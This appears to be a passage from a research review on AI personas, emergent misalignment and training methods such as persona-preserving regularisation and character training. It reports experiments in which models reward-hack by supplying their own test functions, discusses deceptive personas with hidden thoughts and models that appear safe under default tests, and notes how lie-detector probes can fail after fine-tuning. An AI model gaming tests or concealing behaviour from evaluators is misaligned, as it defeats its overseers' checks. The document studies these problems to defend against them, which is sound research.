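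Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used many personas to build a deception detector. They recorded activations for eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact-checker) and the default Assistant. They found the three directions along which these characters differed most, and trained probes only on a response's position along those directions. These probes transferred better to most other datasets than probes trained on all the activations, though they sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. The same approach also helped detect sycophancy. Both models tested were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

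Fine-tuning can also make a detector outdated. In *when role playing do models believe what they say*, prompting a model to play a historical figure barely changed how it represented truth. After emergent misalignment, the direction that best separated true from false statements had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original direction. Falsehoods about historical atrocities also moved 0.28 toward true, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A lie detector can catch a false claim only if the model represents it as false, so it could miss some falsehoods in the models that most need monitoring. A company should therefore retest its detectors after each round of fine-tuning.

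### Persona-preserving regularisation

If a shared default persona carries traits from one context to another, keeping that persona fixed during training should stop the traits from spreading. Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a method called persona-preserving regularisation. The model learns the task under one system prompt, and a penalty discourages any change in how it responds without a system prompt.

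The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Let *f*₀ be the original model's distribution over responses to a request *x* without a system prompt, and *f* the trained model's. In supervised fine-tuning, the model minimises

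task error + average over *x* of KL(*f*₀ ‖ *f*).

In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reverse the order and add a weight *w*, which they set to 0.05:

task error + *w* × average over *x* of KL(*f* ‖ *f*₀).

The reversed version penalises new behaviour more heavily. Suppose the original model cheats in 0.1% of responses and the trained model in 50%. If we count only whether a response cheats, the first divergence is about 0.7 and the reversed one is about 2.8.

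They tested the reversed version on programming problems with the loophole described earlier, which let the model supply its own test function. The table shows the range of cheating rates across four system prompts and the average accuracy across the same four. "Ordinary penalty" means a penalty on changes under the training prompt.

| Training | Reward hacking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
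| Reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| With the ordinary penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The new method removed almost all the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy, while the ordinary penalty removed the cheating but also most of the gain. The new method was about 4 points more accurate on 150 test problems. This advantage is less certain than the fall in cheating, because each figure comes from three training runs that often differed by several points.

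Cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where no penalty applied, so the method didn't confine cheating to one persona in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the loophole at all, so reinforcement learning had few chances to reward it. This is plausible because the original model never cheated in their tests.

In supervised fine-tuning, where the examples show the behaviour directly, the penalty did confine it to the training prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking under a prompt calling it "a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%. For goblins, the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. The penalty is useful when a developer wants a habit in only one setting. If the habit is harmful,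 the model would look safe in the default test but misbehave under one prompt, much like the models that Dubiński and colleagues warn about.

A preserved persona also doesn't easily explain why the goblin trait stayed confined to the system prompt used in training. That prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", presumably brings out nearly the same character as no system prompt, and the trait normally spreads widely when learned under it. If the penalty had held that character fixed, the model should have had trouble learning the trait with or without the prompt. Instead, it seems to have learned to tell whether the prompt was present. Mixing the model's own original responses, without a system prompt, into the task examples worked about as well as the penalty.

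So the method should also work if the trait-level view is true. A general disposition to cheat would show without a system prompt, and the penalty would push against it there. The model could then reduce both parts of its error only by not learning the disposition or by making it depend on the prompt. The two views imply different choices of reference prompt. If a shared default persona matters, holding the Assistant fixed should protect the merchant and the angel better than holding the merchant fixed protects the Assistant and the angel. Zhao and colleagues used only the default as the reference, so they didn't test this.

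*BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies its penalty inside the model, when fine-tuning strengthens any of a small set of features that control misalignment. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subject areas without hurting performance on the task. The misalignment came back with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. A penalty on responses doesn't depend on finding the right features, but it constrains the model only under the prompts the developer chooses.

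### Skills without dispositions

*Concrete research ideas on AI personas* credits Sam Marks with a more ambitious idea. If capabilities spread between personas but propensities do not, a developer could train a misaligned persona on data that teaches both useful skills and bad habits, then use only an aligned persona, which would have the skills without the habits.

On the trait-level view this fails, because the bad habits would reach the aligned persona too. For it to work, the habits must stay with the persona they were trained into while the skills spread to the aligned one. The one-layer calculation discussed earlier gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. It treats skills and habits alike, so an unusual training prompt that keeps a habit from spreading should also keep a skill from spreading. Skills and habits are also sometimes hard to separate. For example, the same training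 examples would teach a model both the skill of spotting a flaw in a grader and the habit of exploiting it.

The proposal needs evidence that a skill can carry over to another prompt without a bad habit learned alongside it, and the reinforcement learning results of Zhao and colleagues don't provide it. They trained the model as an expert programmer, and its accuracy also rose from 39.3% to 44.9% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. The model didn't cheat under that prompt, but it didn't cheat as the expert programmer either, so the experiment couldn't test whether a bad habit would carry over with the skill. A proper test would need a training persona that still misbehaves.

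The aligned persona would also have to stay in place when someone tries to dislodge it. The project list includes a contest in which one team trains a model on data known to cause misalignment and another tries to bring the misalignment out. In the inoculated models of Dubiński and colleagues, even innocent prompts resembling the training prompt brought out misalignment, which suggests that the second team would often win. Another question on the list is whether a deceptive persona could have private thoughts that the aligned persona can't access. If it could, questioning the aligned persona would not reveal them.

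### Characters that resist misalignment

A developer could instead strengthen the Assistant before any harmful training. *Context Awareness*, a project from early 2026, started with models that other researchers had given one of 11 characters, including good, humorous, mathematical, sarcastic and sycophantic ones. For each character, those researchers listed traits and varied situations in which to apply them, trained the model to prefer answers that fit, and then trained it on in-character reflections about itself. The project then fine-tuned each model on bad medical, financial or sports advice and asked it the eight standard questions, 50 times each.

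Without character training, Qwen 2.5 7B gave severely misaligned answers 7.0% of the time, meaning answers that a judge scored at 30 or below out of 100. Training on any of the 11 characters lowered the rate, to between 4.4% for humour and 6.0% for a character written to enjoy causing harm covertly. After training on bad medical advice alone, the humour character reduced the rate from 13.0% to 8.8%, even though humour is unrelated to medical safety.

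After financial training, however, the mathematical and nonchalant characters did slightly worse than the model without a character, at 5.2% and 4.8% compared with 4.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the good and loving characters gave no severely misaligned answers in 1,200 tries, but the sarcastic one gave them 17.2% of the time. Its average score was 66 out of 100, compared with 85 for Llama without a character. A judge may score a sarcastic character badly even before harmful training, so emergent misalignment may not account for the whole difference.

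The benefit on Qwen is small for some characters. The difference between 7.0% and 6.0% is 12 answers out of 1,200, which could easily be chance. All 11 comparisons also use the same baseline. The judge may have missed the covertly harmful character's malice, as the project acknowledges.

On the persona-mediated view, character training could make the Assistant harder to displace. A humorous character also gives bad advice an innocent explanation, since the advice might be a joke. But a malicious character should make harmful training more effective, not less, unless the character was only hiding the effect. The trait-level view has a similar problem, because training in kindness and in covert harm should push a disposition to harm in opposite directions. The content of the character made a large difference in Llama, so the Llama results fit both views better than the Qwen results do.

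The project favours the explanation that character training teaches a model to distinguish a narrow lesson from a statement about who it is. But when it tested a character written around that skill alone, 7.9% of the model's answers were severely misaligned, more than without any character. It also considers the simpler possibility that any earlier training makes the model's behaviour harder to change. Researchers could test this by giving a copy the same amount of further training on ordinary answers with no particular character, and checking that every copy learned the bad medical advice equally well. The project found that the good character's activations moved less along a misalignment direction, but it derived this direction from how the model without a character had moved, which made that result more likely.

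### Models trained to misbehave

Almost all the evidence about the two views comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it. In June 2026, Daniel Tan and his colleagues warned in Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* that such training often damages a model in unrelated ways. They tested emergently misaligned models, models made with the character-training method from *Context Awareness*, and models with hidden faults from the AuditBench collection. Most did well on a general knowledge test, but almost all had less consistent preferences than the original models, and they followed instructions less well.

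Some of the failures were odd. One model's rate of correctly formatted reasoning dropped from 100% to 56%. Among 18,584 responses from another group, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the question.

Commenters disputed how serious this is. One who had worked on AuditBench said the team trained those models without reasoning, which would explain the broken format. Another argued that a poetic or flattering character shouldn't be expected to follow instructions like a normal assistant, and that the results matter for tests of auditing methods but not for work on emergent misalignment or extreme characters. However, the results do seem to matter for studying how a trait spreads, since damage of this kind can be mistaken for spread between personas.

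How much the warning matters depends on the model's purpose. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which show how hard a problem could get and needn't be realistic, from models meant to behave realistically. A damaged model can still show that training on bad medical advice can produce a wish for power, but it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a commercial model, or by what mechanism. Methods of looking inside models have the same limitation, since Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on how it was trained.

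A comparison copy may be more or less damaged than the copy being tested, so researchers could report preference consistency and instruction-following for both. They could also give more weight to results from models that stay close to the original. Arcadia Alignment found that no model in its set stayed close on every test.
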